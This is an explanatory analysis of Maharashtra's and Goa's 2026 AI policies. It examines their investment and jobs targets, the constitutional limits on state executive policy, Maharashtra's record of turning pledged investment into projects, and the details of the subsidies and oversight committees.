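# Maharashtra's AI Policy 2026 and Goa's AI Policy 2026

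## What the two states decided and what a state AI policy can do

The Maharashtra AI Policy 2026 and the Goa Artificial Intelligence Policy 2026 are plans by two neighbouring states on India's west coast to attract artificial intelligence (AI) businesses, train people in AI and use it in public services. At the 2011 census, Maharashtra, whose capital is Mumbai, had 112 million people, and Goa, India's smallest state by area, had under 1.5 million. Maharashtra's cabinet approved its policy on 29 April 2026. Goa's government presented a draft on the same day and unveiled the final version on 22 October.

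### The decisions and their dates

Maharashtra's chief minister, Devendra Fadnavis, chaired the cabinet meeting of 29 April. The state wants to attract Rs 10,000 crore of investment and create more than 150,000 jobs by 2031, according to *Maharashtra announces AI Policy 2026 to boost industry, governance and public services* (2026), a report from India's public broadcaster, News On AIR. The government hopes companies and others will invest the Rs 10,000 crore, and has not promised to spend that sum itself.

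The Hitavada's *Mah announces AI policy, envisages Rs 10,000 cr investment* quotes the official statement on the decision, in which Fadnavis said that AI would reshape about 70 per cent of jobs in the coming years and that the state should therefore update the policy periodically. Ashish Shelar, the minister for electronics, information technology and AI, called large-scale employment the primary objective. The following account of the policy's contents relies on press reports of the cabinet's statement, not on the policy's text.

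Goa began with a draft and asked for comments. Its IT minister, Rohan Khaunte, recalled in remarks carried by Goa Plus News that on 13 March he had promised a framework within 100 days. He presented the draft 47 days after that promise, at a press conference covered in PSU Watch's *Goa Govt unveils draft AI policy*. On 30 April, the Department of Information Technology, Electronics and Communications (DITE&C), which wrote the draft, issued the Government of Goa's *Public Notice* (2026). The notice gave citizens, companies, universities and civil society 15 days to comment and said that the text would go online on 4 May. *Brief Draft Goa Artificial Intelligence Policy 2026*, from DSCI, an Indian industry body for data protection, confirms the release on that day.

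Under the notice, the 15-day consultation period ran from the publication of the notice, not from the release of the draft. If the department published the notice on the date it bears, the period ended around 15 May, and people had about eleven days with the draft.

CSIS's *States Weekly* (2026), a round-up from a Washington think tank, reported on 6 May that both states had released their AI policies, although its own entry on Goa describes a draft. *Goa's AI leap* (Business Standard, 2026) dates the unveiling of Goa's final policy to 22 October and says the state government plans to spend around Rs 250 crore from its own budget over three years.

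Maharashtra's next administrative step came on 28 October, nearly six months after the cabinet meeting, when the government set up three committees to carry out the policy, one of which can approve subsidies. The agency report of that decision, Free Press Journal's *Maharashtra Sets Up 3 Panels To Monitor AI Projects* (2026), says the state announced the policy on 6 May, a week later than the date given in every account from April. A formal order on 6 May would explain the difference, but the report gives no reason for its date. Most recently, on 4 December, the Marathi newspaper Prahaar's *महाराष्ट्रात AI क्रांतीला वेग!* (2026) reported Rs 24 crore for three AI centres of excellence, in Navi Mumbai, Pune and Nagpur.

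### Lakh, crore and the dollar

Indian budgets and newspapers count in lakh (100,000) and crore (10 million). The "1.5 lakh jobs" in the Maharashtra announcements are 150,000 jobs, and Rs 10,000 crore is 100 billion rupees.

The rupee closed at 94.55 to the US dollar the day before the cabinet met, according to News On AIR's *Rupee depreciates by 36 paise against US dollar* (2026). At that rate, the investment target was worth about $1.06 billion. By 3 December the rupee was at 92.97, according to Nagaland Post's *Rupee falls 2 paise to close at 92.97 against US dollar* (2026). At the December rate, the target is worth about $1.08 billion, one crore is about $108,000, and Goa's Rs 250 crore is about $27 million.

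Large sums in these units are easy to get wrong, even for Indian news agencies. Hindusthan Samachar's *Maharashtra announces its AI policy* describes a Rs 500 crore start-up fund with Rs 2,500 crore each from the government and industry, which would add up to ten times the fund. Mhamunkar (2026) reported in *Maharashtra Approves AI Policy 2026 Targeting ₹10,000 Cr Investment* that the government and the private sector are to contribute equally, so each share should be Rs 250 crore.

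### What a cabinet-approved policy can do

A state AI policy is an executive plan. The state legislature does not vote on it, and a company commits no offence by ignoring it. Under India's Constitution, however, a state government may act without a specific statute on any subject on which its legislature could pass a law, provided that the legislature has approved the spending and the action does not encroach on private rights.

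The Supreme Court made that distinction in 1955, in *Ram Jawaya Kapur v. State of Punjab*. Private publishers had challenged Punjab's use of executive orders to take over the publishing of school textbooks. The court allowed the takeover because the publishers had no legal right to have schools use their books, but it added that a government must obtain legislation before it encroaches on private rights.

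Under this rule, a cabinet can buy computing power, pay for training, subsidise firms and order its departments to audit their own AI systems. It cannot, by policy alone, make a private bank test its lending software for bias. That requires a statute or an agreement in which the bank accepts the condition in return for a grant, a contract or a certificate.

The Government of Goa's *Goa Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy 2026 (Draft)* (2026) limits whom it covers. Its rules apply to state departments, public companies and local councils, and to anyone who receives a government grant, contract or concession for AI work in the state. They also apply to private firms, universities and individuals when they are "voluntarily seeking benefits, certifications, or recognition".

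Other clauses of the draft apply more broadly. One covers AI systems in "critical sectors", including healthcare and tourism, without specifying who must own them. Another covers systems operated from outside Goa that have substantial effects inside it. It is hard to see how the state could enforce either clause against, say, a hotel chain that takes no public money and wants no certificate, unless an existing law already imposes the duty. The draft's list of prohibited uses is more careful because it covers what the government itself will not buy, deploy or permit in public functions it controls.

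In Maharashtra, a department turns a decision into instructions by issuing a Government Resolution (GR), a written order in the name of the state's governor. First the cabinet or an authorised committee approves a proposal. The department responsible then issues a resolution that sets out what officials are to do, on what conditions and, where money is involved, how much they may spend. For example, under a decision published by Maharashtra Police on an AI platform for criminal investigations, the Home Department "will issue a Government Resolution" after a committee's approval.

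A purchase of AI software followed the same path. Outlook Business' *Maharashtra Clears ₹11.26 Cr Sarvam AI Deployment For Govt Departments* describes a resolution to provide Indus, an AI workspace from the Indian company Sarvam AI, to around 2,500 state government users. A committee under the chief secretary, the state's most senior civil servant, had cleared the proposal. Its indicative cost is Rs 5.63 crore for the first year and Rs 11.26 crore, or about $1.2 million, for two years. The cabinet's announcement of the AI policy includes none of these figures, which is typical because officials learn what they may buy from the resolutions issued under a policy.

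The three committees of 28 October were also created by a resolution. Since one resolution can amend or cancel another without a vote in the legislature, the government can revise the policy as often as Fadnavis suggested, and a later government could drop it just as easily. Investors would then have some protection. In *Motilal Padampat Sugar Mills v. State of Uttar Pradesh* (1979), the Supreme Court held a state to its promise of a sales tax exemption because a company had relied on the promise when it set up a factory. But later judgments have allowed governments to withdraw incentives where the public interest requires it.

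### State powers and Union powers

A second limit comes from India's federal system. The 1950 Constitution divides subjects of legislation into a list for the states, a list for the Union (the national government and Parliament) and a shared list. AI is on none of them, so who can legislate on it depends on what the AI is used for.

States control police, public health, agriculture, land and the rates of stamp duty on most documents. Maharashtra can therefore decide whether its police use AI to investigate crimes, and can waive stamp duty, a tax on documents such as property deeds, for AI companies that buy land. States share power over education and electricity with Parliament, whose Acts normally prevail over conflicting state laws.

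The Union has power over communications, and Parliament can also legislate on subjects not named in any of the Constitution's lists. Parliament has used these powers to regulate online platforms, mainly through the Information Technology Act 2000, and to pass a national data protection law. Goa's draft follows this division of powers in part by excluding AI systems that fall solely under national ministries or the defence establishment.

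At the April press conference, Khaunte said that Goa was considering restrictions on social media for children under 16, PSU Watch reported. Goa could keep phones out of its own schools, but ordering platforms to exclude younger users would conflict with the Union's powers over communications, and an AI policy does not let the state bypass those powers.

Two national documents form the background to both state policies. The Digital Personal Data Protection Act 2023 governs how companies and public bodies handle digital personal data. They need a person's consent or another ground listed in the Act, and the maximum fine is Rs 250 crore. A state policy cannot relax these duties. The Act received the president's assent on 11 August 2023, according to Ujiyari's *Maharashtra AI Policy 2026* (2026), a study guide for civil-service candidates. The India AI Governance Guidelines are not legally binding,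 and they recommend relying on existing statutes for now instead of passing a separate AI act. Goa's draft dates the guidelines to February 2026, but the national IT ministry launched them in November 2025, according to the Press Information Bureau, the government's press office.

### The IndiaAI Mission and Maharashtra's seven pillars

Maharashtra says it will carry out its policy along the lines of the IndiaAI Mission, the national government's AI programme. The Union cabinet approved the mission on 7 March 2024 with an outlay, according to Ujiyari, of Rs 10,371.92 crore over five years (about $1.1 billion at the December 2026 exchange rate). That outlay is public spending, whereas Maharashtra's similar figure of Rs 10,000 crore is a target for investment.

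The mission has seven components: shared computing capacity, an innovation centre that develops large AI models, a dataset platform called AIKosh, support for building applications, a skills programme, finance for start-ups, and work on safe and trusted AI.

Maharashtra's policy also has seven parts, which the government calls pillars. Mhamunkar reported that it proposes its own lead body, the Maharashtra AI Mission, to run the work across sectors. The table lists the pillars in Hindusthan Samachar's order. The news agency numbers every pillar except support for small firms, which must therefore be the fourth. The right-hand column shows the nearest component of the national mission.

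| Pillar | Subject in Maharashtra's policy | Nearest IndiaAI Mission component |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | AI infrastructure, including computing power and AI cities | Computing capacity |
| 2 | Local data, including Marathi and tribal languages | AIKosh datasets platform |
| 3 | Advanced AI training centre | Skills programme |
| 4 | AI adoption by micro, small and medium enterprises (MSMEs) | None |
| 5 | Start-ups and incubators | Start-up finance |
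| 6 | Centres of Excellence in six sectors | Application development |
| 7 | Ethical AI and yearly audits of departments | Safe and trusted AI |

The two programmes are closely alike, and Maharashtra plans to link its own data exchange to the national mission's AIKosh. They differ in that the national mission has no separate component for Maharashtra's fourth pillar, and Maharashtra has no pillar equivalent to the national innovation centre. Maharashtra aims to help firms and departments use AI, and none of its seven pillars is for building large models of its own.

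## What the Rs 10,000 crore and 150,000 jobs mean

Headlines about investment in Indian states often confuse four sums of money. An investment target is what a government hopes companies and others will invest by some date, and nobody has promised to pay it. A memorandum of understanding (MoU) is a signed statement that a company intends to invest, usually with an amount and a number of jobs. The company normally pays no penalty if it changes its mind. Realised investment is what the company has actually spent, for example on a building or servers. State outlay is what the government plans to spend from its own budget.

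MoU totals can be unreliable even as a record of companies' intentions. *After Uttarakhand, it's MP* (Goyal, 2026) reports that leaders in neighbouring Madhya Pradesh hailed Rs 30.77 lakh crore of "MoUs" at an investment summit. The state government later renamed them "intent proposals", and the agency in charge of the summit now says it presented the figures it received without verifying them.

Rs 10,000 crore is the amount of investment Maharashtra aims to attract. In April, News On AIR wrote that the policy "targets attracting" that sum by 2031, and The Hitavada wrote that it "envisages" the investment. At Mumbai Tech Week on 29 May, Fadnavis said the state was "looking at attracting" the money, according to News On AIR's *Maharashtra govt to create AI Innovation Regions across the state* (2026). Deccan Chronicle's *Maharashtra Clears ₹10,000 Cr AI Policy* also describes a target, although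 readers could easily take its headline to mean that the cabinet had approved spending on that scale.

### What the state itself has promised to spend

The cabinet's statement, as reported, gives no total budget for the policy. The cabinet approved the policy four weeks after the state's 2026-27 financial year began on 1 April, so the annual budget came too early to include it. PRS Legislative Research's *Maharashtra Budget Analysis 2026-27* lists two technology announcements, a cyber security policy and a data centre in Nagpur for government data. The government can still ask the legislature for more money during the year through supplementary demands.

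The only lump sum of state money in the April announcement was Rs 250 crore, the government's half of the start-up fund. Two smaller amounts have followed: Rs 11.26 crore for Sarvam AI's software, which may come out of ordinary departmental budgets, and, according to Prahaar, Rs 24 crore for centres of excellence. The three total about Rs 285 crore, less than 3 per cent of the investment target. Subsidies will add to that total, and the amount depends on how many companies claim them.

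### Investment per job

The Rs 10,000 crore target comes to Rs 2,000 crore (about $215 million) a year over the roughly five years to 2031. That is about Rs 6.7 lakh (about $7,200) of investment in total for each of the 150,000 jobs.

That is low compared with the state's other announcements. On 16 June 2026 the same cabinet approved an Unmanned Systems Policy for drones, driverless ground vehicles and robotic vessels, which the same department had drawn up. Prokerala's *Maha govt unveils Unmanned Systems Policy, targets Rs 25,000 crore investment* (2026) reports that the government expects the policy to attract Rs 25,000 crore and create more than one lakh "direct and indirect" jobs. Dodmani (2026), in *'₹25,000 Crore, 1 Lakh Jobs'*, attributes the same figures to Shelar, the minister responsible for both policies. The figures work out at Rs 25 lakh per job, nearly four times the figure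 for AI.

Investment per job varies even more among MoUs and approved projects. A district investment conference in Parbhani, a largely rural part of the state, is at the low end, based on Mhamunkar's *Parbhani Secures ₹1,622 Crore Industrial Investment* (2026). A similar conference in Raigad, on the coast near Mumbai, produced far fewer jobs for more money, according to Assainar's *Maharashtra Secures ₹5,480.93 Crore Investment Through 73 Projects* (2026). The five large industrial projects described in Shivalkar's *Maharashtra Approves ₹89,731 Crore Mega Projects to Boost Industrial Growth* (2026) have the highest investment per job. The table also includes two much larger rounds of MoUs. The state signed one at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January, according to News On AIR's *Maharashtra CM Devendra Fadnavis says MoUs worth ₹30 lakh crore signed* (2026), and the other at Invest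 Maharashtra in October, according to Business Standard's *Maharashtra's ₹8.6 trn litmus test* (2026).

| Announcement (all 2026) | Investment, Rs crore | Jobs | Rs lakh per job |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Policy (target) | 10,000 | 150,000 | 6.7 |
| Parbhani district MoUs | 1,622 | 15,617 | 10 |
| Unmanned Systems Policy (target) | 25,000 | 100,000 | 25 |
| Davos MoUs | 3,000,000 | 4,000,000 | 75 |
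| Raigad district commitments | 5,481 | 4,413 | 120 |
| Invest Maharashtra MoUs | 857,000 | 291,000 | 290 |
| Five large industrial projects | 89,731 | 20,000 | 450 |

A figure of Rs 6.7 lakh per job makes sense if officials expect most of the 150,000 people to work in software and services. A software company needs laptops and office space, and most of its costs are salaries, so it can employ many people with little capital. A data centre or battery factory needs a lot of equipment and few staff.

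The ratios don't show what each job costs taxpayers, because nearly all the money is supposed to come from private sources. They also don't measure pay or how long the jobs last. Every number in the table is a hope or a promise, so a low ratio may only reflect an optimistic jobs estimate.

The October agreements, which include data centres, semiconductors and renewable energy, imply about Rs 2.9 crore of investment per job. If the whole Rs 10,000 crore AI investment target went into projects of that kind, it would create around 3,400 jobs. Creating 150,000 would take about Rs 4.4 lakh crore, 44 times the target. The state could therefore reach its investment target with a few data centres and still miss its jobs target almost completely.

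### Which jobs count, and who counts them

The government has been less precise about AI jobs than about drone jobs. Its June statement on unmanned systems specified direct and indirect jobs, while the reports of the April decision refer only to "jobs" or "employment opportunities". An indirect job is one that a project supports elsewhere, such as with a caterer or a building contractor. Analysts estimate indirect jobs by multiplying the number of direct ones, and a generous multiplier can double the total even if no one hires more people. The AI target is much more ambitious than the drone target if it covers only direct jobs, but if it includes indirect ones, the number of people working in AI itself could be far below 150,000.

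It is also unclear whether the jobs must be new. Maharashtra already has a large software industry in Mumbai and Pune, and a data analyst there who starts using AI tools and becomes an "AI engineer" does not add a job to the state. Training figures can also be mistaken for new jobs. According to Mhamunkar, the policy includes a plan to train two lakh young people and professionals, and many of those professionals presumably already have jobs.

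Under the resolution of 28 October, one of the three new committees is to review progress every quarter, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Maharashtra Govt Sets Up 3-Tier Panels to Oversee AI Policy, Approve Incentives* (2026). These reviews could catch problems early, but only if the committee knows how many AI jobs the state had in April 2026, and the cabinet's statement, as reported, gave no such figure. Payroll records from the Employees' Provident Fund Organisation, the national body for retirement savings, would give the committee an independent check on hiring by formal employers, but would not show which new employees work on AI.

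Two wrong job totals are also in circulation. A machine-made web page, *Maharashtra Unveils Ambitious AI Policy* (2026), gives "125 lakh jobs", or 12.5 million. The other total, 1.5 million, is unrelated to the AI policy. News On AIR's *Maharashtra signs 19 MoUs worth 14.50 lakh crore at World Economic Forum* (2026) and IntelliNews' *India’s Maharashtra secures record investment pledges at Davos* (2026) both show that it refers to jobs from 19 MoUs signed on the first day at Davos in January.

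### The 70 per cent remark

Fadnavis's remark that AI will change about 70 per cent of jobs is about existing work, not the 150,000 jobs. Changing a job neither eliminates it nor creates a new one. For example, the 70 per cent includes an accountant whose software now drafts tax returns but who may be as busy as before.

Mhamunkar and Hindusthan Samachar both carried the remark in April without giving a source. Two well-known estimates contain the same number, but neither is a forecast of the share of jobs in Maharashtra that AI will change. In 2023 the consultancy McKinsey estimated that existing technology could automate activities that take up 60 to 70 per cent of employees' time. In 2025 the networking site LinkedIn predicted that 70 per cent of the skills used in most jobs would change by 2030. The chief minister may have had one of these estimates in mind.

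Taken literally, the remark makes the jobs target look very small. The 2011 census counted about 49 million workers in Maharashtra, many of them on farms. Seventy per cent of that is about 35 million people, more than 200 times the 150,000 jobs the policy is supposed to create. If Fadnavis is even roughly right, what happens to existing workers will matter far more to the state than the new jobs.

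### How large the target is

Rs 10,000 crore is small compared with the data-centre and AI investments that companies have announced in Maharashtra. In January 2025 Amazon Web Services announced $8.3 billion for cloud infrastructure there, about Rs 77,000 crore at the December 2026 exchange rate. A year later the Mumbai region's development authority signed two MoUs worth $26 billion in AI and sustainable industry (Minhas, 2026, *MMRDA signs $26 bn MoUs in AI and sustainable industry at WEF*). The two largest proposals disclosed from the October round are Akshat Greentech's, which includes data centres and is worth around Rs 1 lakh crore, and the Sterlite Group's, which is for digital infrastructure and semiconductors and is worth around Rs 84,500 crore.

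The closest comparison is the "AI Innovation City" that the Tata Group proposes to build on 300 acres near Navi Mumbai's airport, with AI data centres and high-performance computing. *Maharashtra Govt, Tata Group Work On Time-Bound Roadmap* (Bhagwat, 2026) reports that the state government was working with Tata in September on a timetable for the $11 billion project. At about Rs 1.02 lakh crore, the project is ten times the policy's target. If Tata built a tenth of it by 2031, the state could declare the target met. But *Davos 2026* (NDTV, 2026) shows that Tata committed to the project at the Davos meeting in January, three months before the cabinet approved the policy.

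The target's significance therefore depends mainly on whether such projects count, which the cabinet's statement, as reported, does not make clear. If the state means only start-ups, software firms and small businesses adopting AI, Rs 10,000 crore is a substantial amount. If it includes data centres, the target is so low that the government would almost certainly reach it. The policy's first pillar includes AI cities and computing power, which suggests that data centres count, but the low investment per job suggests that they do not.

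### Maharashtra's record on pledged investment

All the large sums in those comparisons are pledges, and Maharashtra's past pledges have only partly turned into projects. It is hard to say what share did, because the government's figures keep changing.

Lokmat Times' *Outcome of CM Fadnavis’ Davos visit* (2025) reports a speech, posted by Fadnavis's team in June 2025, in which he put Maharashtra's MoU conversion rate over the previous ten years at 80 to 91 per cent, against 35 to 45 per cent nationally. Seven months later at Davos, he put the state's rate at 55 to 60 per cent, according to Asianet Newsable's *Fadnavis Touts High MoU Conversion Rate at Davos* (2026). ETV Bharat reported him as saying 50 to 55 per cent, against a usual 25 to 30 per cent. By November, Business Standard was quoting around 55 per cent for the state and 35 per cent for the country. A ten-year rate should not fall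 that far in seven months, so he was probably not measuring the same thing each time.

He claims a higher rate for the agreements signed at Davos in 2025, and sources word this claim differently too. News On AIR reported in January 2026 that 75 per cent of the investment pledged there had "fructified on ground". Asianet Newsable reported that 75 per cent of the MoUs had been "acted upon", which could mean only an application for land. A press release on PR Newswire links the 75 per cent to land allocation and faster approvals.

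The weaker meaning is far more plausible. The 2025 Davos agreements were worth about Rs 16 lakh crore, so three quarters of them would be Rs 12 lakh crore. Maharashtra's economy produced about $660 billion, or some Rs 61 lakh crore, in 2025-26. For that much investment to have arrived within a year, companies would have had to spend the equivalent of a fifth of the state's annual output on these agreements. The state expects its 2026 agreements to take longer, materialising over three to seven years, according to Outlook Business' *MoUs of ₹L0 lakh Crore Signed in Davos*.

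Between January and August 2024, companies filed plans to invest Rs 116,217 crore in Maharashtra, while projects that began business in those months were worth Rs 27,357 crore, or about 24 per cent of that amount, according to the state's Economic Survey for 2025-26, as reported in Rediff's *Maharashtra Economic Survey*. Most projects that opened in 2024 must have filed their plans in earlier years, so this is not a true conversion rate, and it understates the share of plans carried out when new plans are growing quickly. Still, *Maharashtra Economic Survey Reveals Investment Implementation Gap* (Mhamunkar, 2026) also reports that the survey identified the gap as significant.

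If data centres count, the state could still meet its AI investment target even if only a small share of pledges turns into investment. At 25 per cent, the low end of the range Fadnavis described as usual in India, getting Rs 10,000 crore of investment would take Rs 40,000 crore of AI pledges, and Sterlite's proposal alone is twice that.

Land and electricity are more likely obstacles, at least for large projects. In August, 97 MoUs needed nearly 75,234 acres in total, according to Mhamunkar (2026), in *Maharashtra*, and Fadnavis told officials to speed up the purchase of more than 66,000 acres for industrial estates. Business Standard reported that farmers near Bhiwandi, north-east of Mumbai, are among those resisting. Investors complain that power is cheaper in Chhattisgarh. These difficulties matter a great deal to data centres, but most of the promised AI jobs would have to come from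 software companies in rented offices, where they matter very little.

The government could settle much of the argument by publishing an account of each MoU, showing how much money has actually been invested and how far the project has got. Abhay Deshpande, a columnist in the Marathi newspaper Kesari, proposed this in *औद्योगिक अनास्था* (2026), arguing that it should happen before the state's leaders go back to Davos. He was writing after a national minister told Parliament that 36,211 businesses had closed in Maharashtra in five years. Fadnavis replied that more than three quarters of them had never operated. Deshpande asked whether officials had ever subtracted the investment and jobs once credited to those companies.

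## Subsidies for companies and who approves them

To help bring in the Rs 10,000 crore, Maharashtra is offering AI companies subsidies, tax relief and refunds of some expenses. The cabinet's statement, as reported, gives rates and some upper limits, but few of the conditions that will determine how much a company gets. CSIS's round-up links to the texts of several other states' measures but cites only a press release for this policy.

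### Incentives for investors

The main offer is a capital subsidy of up to 20 per cent of a company's fixed capital investment, according to The Hitavada. Fixed capital usually means land, buildings and equipment that a business keeps for years, so it presumably includes servers and AI chips. If so, a company that buys servers for Rs 10 crore could claim up to Rs 2 crore. Salaries and cloud computing bills would not count because they are running costs.

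It is less clear which companies qualify. Shelar also promised subsidies for machinery in "AI-driven industries", which is probably the same incentive under another name. "AI-driven industries" could include a car factory that uses AI to spot faulty parts. For a Rs 500 crore factory with a Rs 5 crore inspection system, the maximum subsidy would be Rs 100 crore if the whole factory counted, but Rs 1 crore if only the AI system did.

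The cabinet's statement, as reported, sets no maximum subsidy in rupees. There is almost certainly a cap or an exclusion for the biggest projects, because 20 per cent of Tata's proposed campus near Navi Mumbai would be about Rs 20,000 crore, twice the policy's investment target. Even without projects of that size, the subsidy could be expensive. If companies invested the targeted Rs 10,000 crore, all in fixed capital, and all received the full 20 per cent, the state would owe them Rs 2,000 crore, about seven times the Rs 285 crore of state money announced so far.

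Companies would also pay no stamp duty. In Maharashtra's large cities the tax is about 6 or 7 per cent of a property's price, so the exemption would mainly help companies that buy land or premises rather than rent a small office. Even after cabinet approval, the Maharashtra Stamp Act requires the government to publish a rule or order in its official gazette before it can waive the duty.

The electricity incentive is Rs 2 per unit (one kilowatt-hour) for ten years. Deccan Chronicle reports it as "up to 10 years", which would allow officials to grant a shorter period. If a company pays Rs 10 a unit, the incentive cuts its bill by a fifth. The state could refund the company or have the electricity supplier charge it less. If the state chooses lower bills, India's Electricity Act requires it to pay the supplier in advance.

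The ten years presumably start when a company qualifies, so the state could be paying long after 2031. A company that qualified in the policy's last year could claim until about 2041, and the legislature would have to approve the money every year until then.

The other incentives are refunds with much lower limits:

- Up to Rs 8 lakh (about $8,600) for the cost of a domestic patent and up to Rs 10 lakh for an international one.
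- Up to Rs 25 lakh for the cost of certification.
- Up to Rs 25 lakh for rent at international exhibitions, which Deccan Chronicle and Hindusthan Samachar include but The Hitavada leaves out.

The domestic patent limit is generous, since official fees in India are low and most of the cost is lawyers' fees. The international limit is tight because a patent in the United States alone often costs more than Rs 10 lakh. Indian law excludes computer programs and algorithms as such from patent protection, so many AI companies will have little to patent in India.

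The value of all three refunds depends on whether the limit applies to each claim or to each company. A company with ten foreign patents could recover up to Rs 1 crore if the limit is per patent, but only Rs 10 lakh if it is per company. The cabinet's statement, as reported, does not list which certificates qualify for the certification refund. An obvious candidate is ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for how organisations manage AI.

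### What a company investing Rs 50 crore could receive

Suppose a company invests Rs 50 crore (about $5.4 million) and uses 10 million units of electricity a year. Both figures are assumptions and don't come from the policy. The table shows the most the company could receive if it qualified for everything at the full rate.

| Incentive | Assumption | Maximum, Rs crore |
|---|---|---|
| Capital subsidy | All Rs 50 crore counts as fixed capital | 10 |
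| Electricity incentive | Rs 2 crore a year for ten years | 20 |
| Stamp duty exemption | Rs 10 crore of the investment is property, with duty at 6 per cent | 0.6 |
| Patents, certification and exhibitions | One claim of each kind at the limit | 0.7 |
| Total | | 31.3 |

The total is over 60 per cent of the original investment, compared with the policy's best-known rate of 20 per cent. Most of it comes from the electricity incentive, which the company would receive in ten yearly payments of Rs 2 crore. At an interest rate of 8 per cent, those payments are worth about Rs 13.4 crore today, still more than the capital subsidy.

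The company in this example draws an average of just over one megawatt. A data centre averaging 50 megawatts would use 438 million units a year. At Rs 2 a unit, it could claim about Rs 88 crore a year, or Rs 876 crore over ten years, which is three times all the state money announced so far. A limit on electricity claims, or a rule excluding data centres, would therefore affect the policy's cost more than anything in the April announcement.

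Software companies, which would have to provide most of the promised jobs, stand to gain much less. If we assume that one has 200 employees, Rs 2 lakh of equipment per employee and an average salary of Rs 10 lakh a year, its fixed capital is Rs 4 crore and its maximum capital subsidy is Rs 80 lakh, or 4 per cent of one year's salaries. It would also save little on electricity, because its bill is small, and almost nothing on stamp duty if it rents its office. The most valuable incentives therefore go to companies that spend heavily on buildings, machines and electricity, even though Shelar called employment the policy's primary objective.

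### Grants and venture capital for start-ups

Maharashtra plans 12 incubators, which give young companies workspace, advice and introductions to investors. It also plans grants of up to Rs 1 crore (about $108,000) for each start-up. Hindusthan Samachar reports that each "will receive" a grant, but The Hitavada writes that each "will be eligible", which is more plausible because a thousand full grants would cost Rs 1,000 crore. Officials will therefore have to choose among applicants. The cabinet's statement, as reported, does not specify the number of grants or whether a start-up must first join an incubator.

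Women-led start-ups can get more than the ordinary grant, but reports differ on the limit. The Hitavada and Hindusthan Samachar both put it at Rs 1.25 crore. Deccan Chronicle reports additional help of up to Rs 2.5 crore, which would bring the total, including the ordinary grant, to as much as Rs 3.5 crore.

The lower figure is almost certainly right. All three reports also mention an extra 25 per cent for women-led start-ups, which would raise Rs 1 crore to Rs 1.25 crore. The extra Rs 25 lakh (Rs 0.25 crore) is exactly a tenth of Deccan Chronicle's figure, so someone probably misplaced a decimal point.

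The reports mention the 25 per cent in addition to the Rs 1.25 crore. If it were a separate benefit, the maximum would be about Rs 1.56 crore, but the statement more likely gave the same increase twice, once in rupees and once as a percentage. Only the policy's Government Resolution could settle this and what "women-led" means. A rule that women must own most of the shares would exclude some companies with a female chief executive.

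Unlike the grants, which start-ups keep, the Rs 500 crore venture fund would buy shares in companies and make money if the shares rise in value. The state could in principle get its Rs 250 crore back, or lose it. The private sector is only "expected" to contribute the other Rs 250 crore. If investors put in less, the state will have to accept a smaller fund or pay a larger share of it.

Maharashtra also hopes to produce at least one AI "unicorn", a privately owned start-up worth at least $1 billion (about Rs 9,300 crore at the December exchange rate). Buying a tenth of such a company would cost Rs 930 crore, nearly twice the size of the fund, so the fund will have to invest years earlier, when companies are small and most are likely to fail.

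It is unclear who will choose these companies. The October committees' reported powers cover incentives and subsidies but not share purchases. Other Indian states have usually left such decisions to professional fund managers.

### Support for 5,000 small firms

The state plans to pay part of the cost of adopting AI for micro, small and medium enterprises. News On AIR (2026), Hindusthan Samachar and Deccan Chronicle report a subsidy of 20 per cent, while The Hitavada, which follows the official statement closely, reports "up to 20 per cent", which would allow smaller subsidies.

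A firm that spends Rs 10 lakh (about $10,800) on AI would receive a subsidy of at most Rs 2 lakh and pay the rest itself. If all 5,000 firms spent that much, the state would pay at most Rs 100 crore of the Rs 500 crore total. The Rs 10 lakh figure is an assumption. If firms spent an average of Rs 2 lakh each, the subsidy would cost the state up to Rs 20 crore, and if they spent Rs 50 lakh each, it would cost up to Rs 500 crore.

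A limit per firm would matter here too, because a medium-sized enterprise that spent Rs 5 crore on AI could claim Rs 1 crore, as much as 50 firms in the first example combined.

The scheme's 5,000 places are enough for fewer than one in 1,000 of the state's registered MSMEs. Maharashtra had 63.85 lakh of them in December 2025, according to *Maharashtra State MSME Policy*, a handbook from the Institute of Chartered Accountants of India, citing the state's Economic Survey. But more than 97 per cent are micro enterprises, and the average registered firm has about four workers. Few businesses of that size are likely to spend Rs 10 lakh on AI. If only small and medium-sized firms applied, there would be a place for about one in 35.

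The state also plans a central platform called the Maha AI Tools Hub, and Shelar promised 50 AI tools and examples of how to use them. These could help a four-person workshop more than the subsidy, since it may have no one who can judge whether a product is good. It is not clear whether firms must choose tools from the hub to get the subsidy. Such a rule would make fraud harder, but it would also give companies whose products officials list a large advantage over competitors.

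How the state defines "implementation cost" will matter just as much. Most small firms would pay for AI by monthly subscription, and they may need to spend more on training staff and organising their records than on the software. If the state covers only equipment and licences, many will get far less than a fifth of their actual costs.

### The three committees

The resolution of 28 October, as reported by Free Press Journal, divides responsibility for the policy among three committees.

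The State Level Steering Committee, headed by the chief secretary, sets the overall direction and must meet at least once every six months. Its members include senior officials from finance, industries, planning, revenue, energy, higher and technical education, and skills and employment. The incentives depend on several of these departments, since finance controls budgets, revenue administers stamp duty, and energy would have to help arrange the electricity incentive.

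The Executive Committee approves incentives and subsidies. The committee is led by the secretary of the Department of Electronics, Information Technology and Artificial Intelligence, the senior civil servant under Shelar. The committee also coordinates projects that involve several departments, arranges partnerships with AI companies and research institutions, and reviews progress every quarter. If the quarters run from the date of the resolution, the first review is due in late January 2027.

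The Technical Committee examines each proposal, checks that the applicant is eligible and recommends suitable cases to the Executive Committee. It also monitors projects after approval.

It is sensible to separate the technical check from the final decision, because an engineer can judge whether a product really uses AI and a senior official can decide whether it deserves public money. The separation should also make it harder for a company to get a subsidy by persuading one person.

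One department has too many roles. It wrote the policy, its minister has promised 150,000 jobs, and its secretary heads the Executive Committee, which hands out subsidies and reviews the results. Its officials therefore have good reason to approve projects and little reason to report failures. The steering committee, which includes the finance department, could act as a check, but it may meet only twice a year. Free Press Journal names only the head of the Executive Committee, so finance officials may also sit on it. If they don't, they should join it at least when it considers large claims.

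### From application to payment

A company will presumably apply through the online portal announced in the October resolution, although Free Press Journal says only that the portal will help carry out the policy. The Technical Committee then checks the proposal and, if satisfied, passes it to the Executive Committee for a decision. Free Press Journal mentions no deadline for that decision and no right of appeal.

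How an approved company gets its money is less clear. For patents, certification and exhibition rent, the cabinet promised reimbursement, so a company must pay first and claim afterwards. The capital subsidy will probably work similarly. ICAI notes that under Maharashtra's earlier industrial policies, companies had to complete "effective steps", such as taking possession of land or premises, before they could claim. The general industrial policy of December 2025 also sets deadlines for completing an investment.

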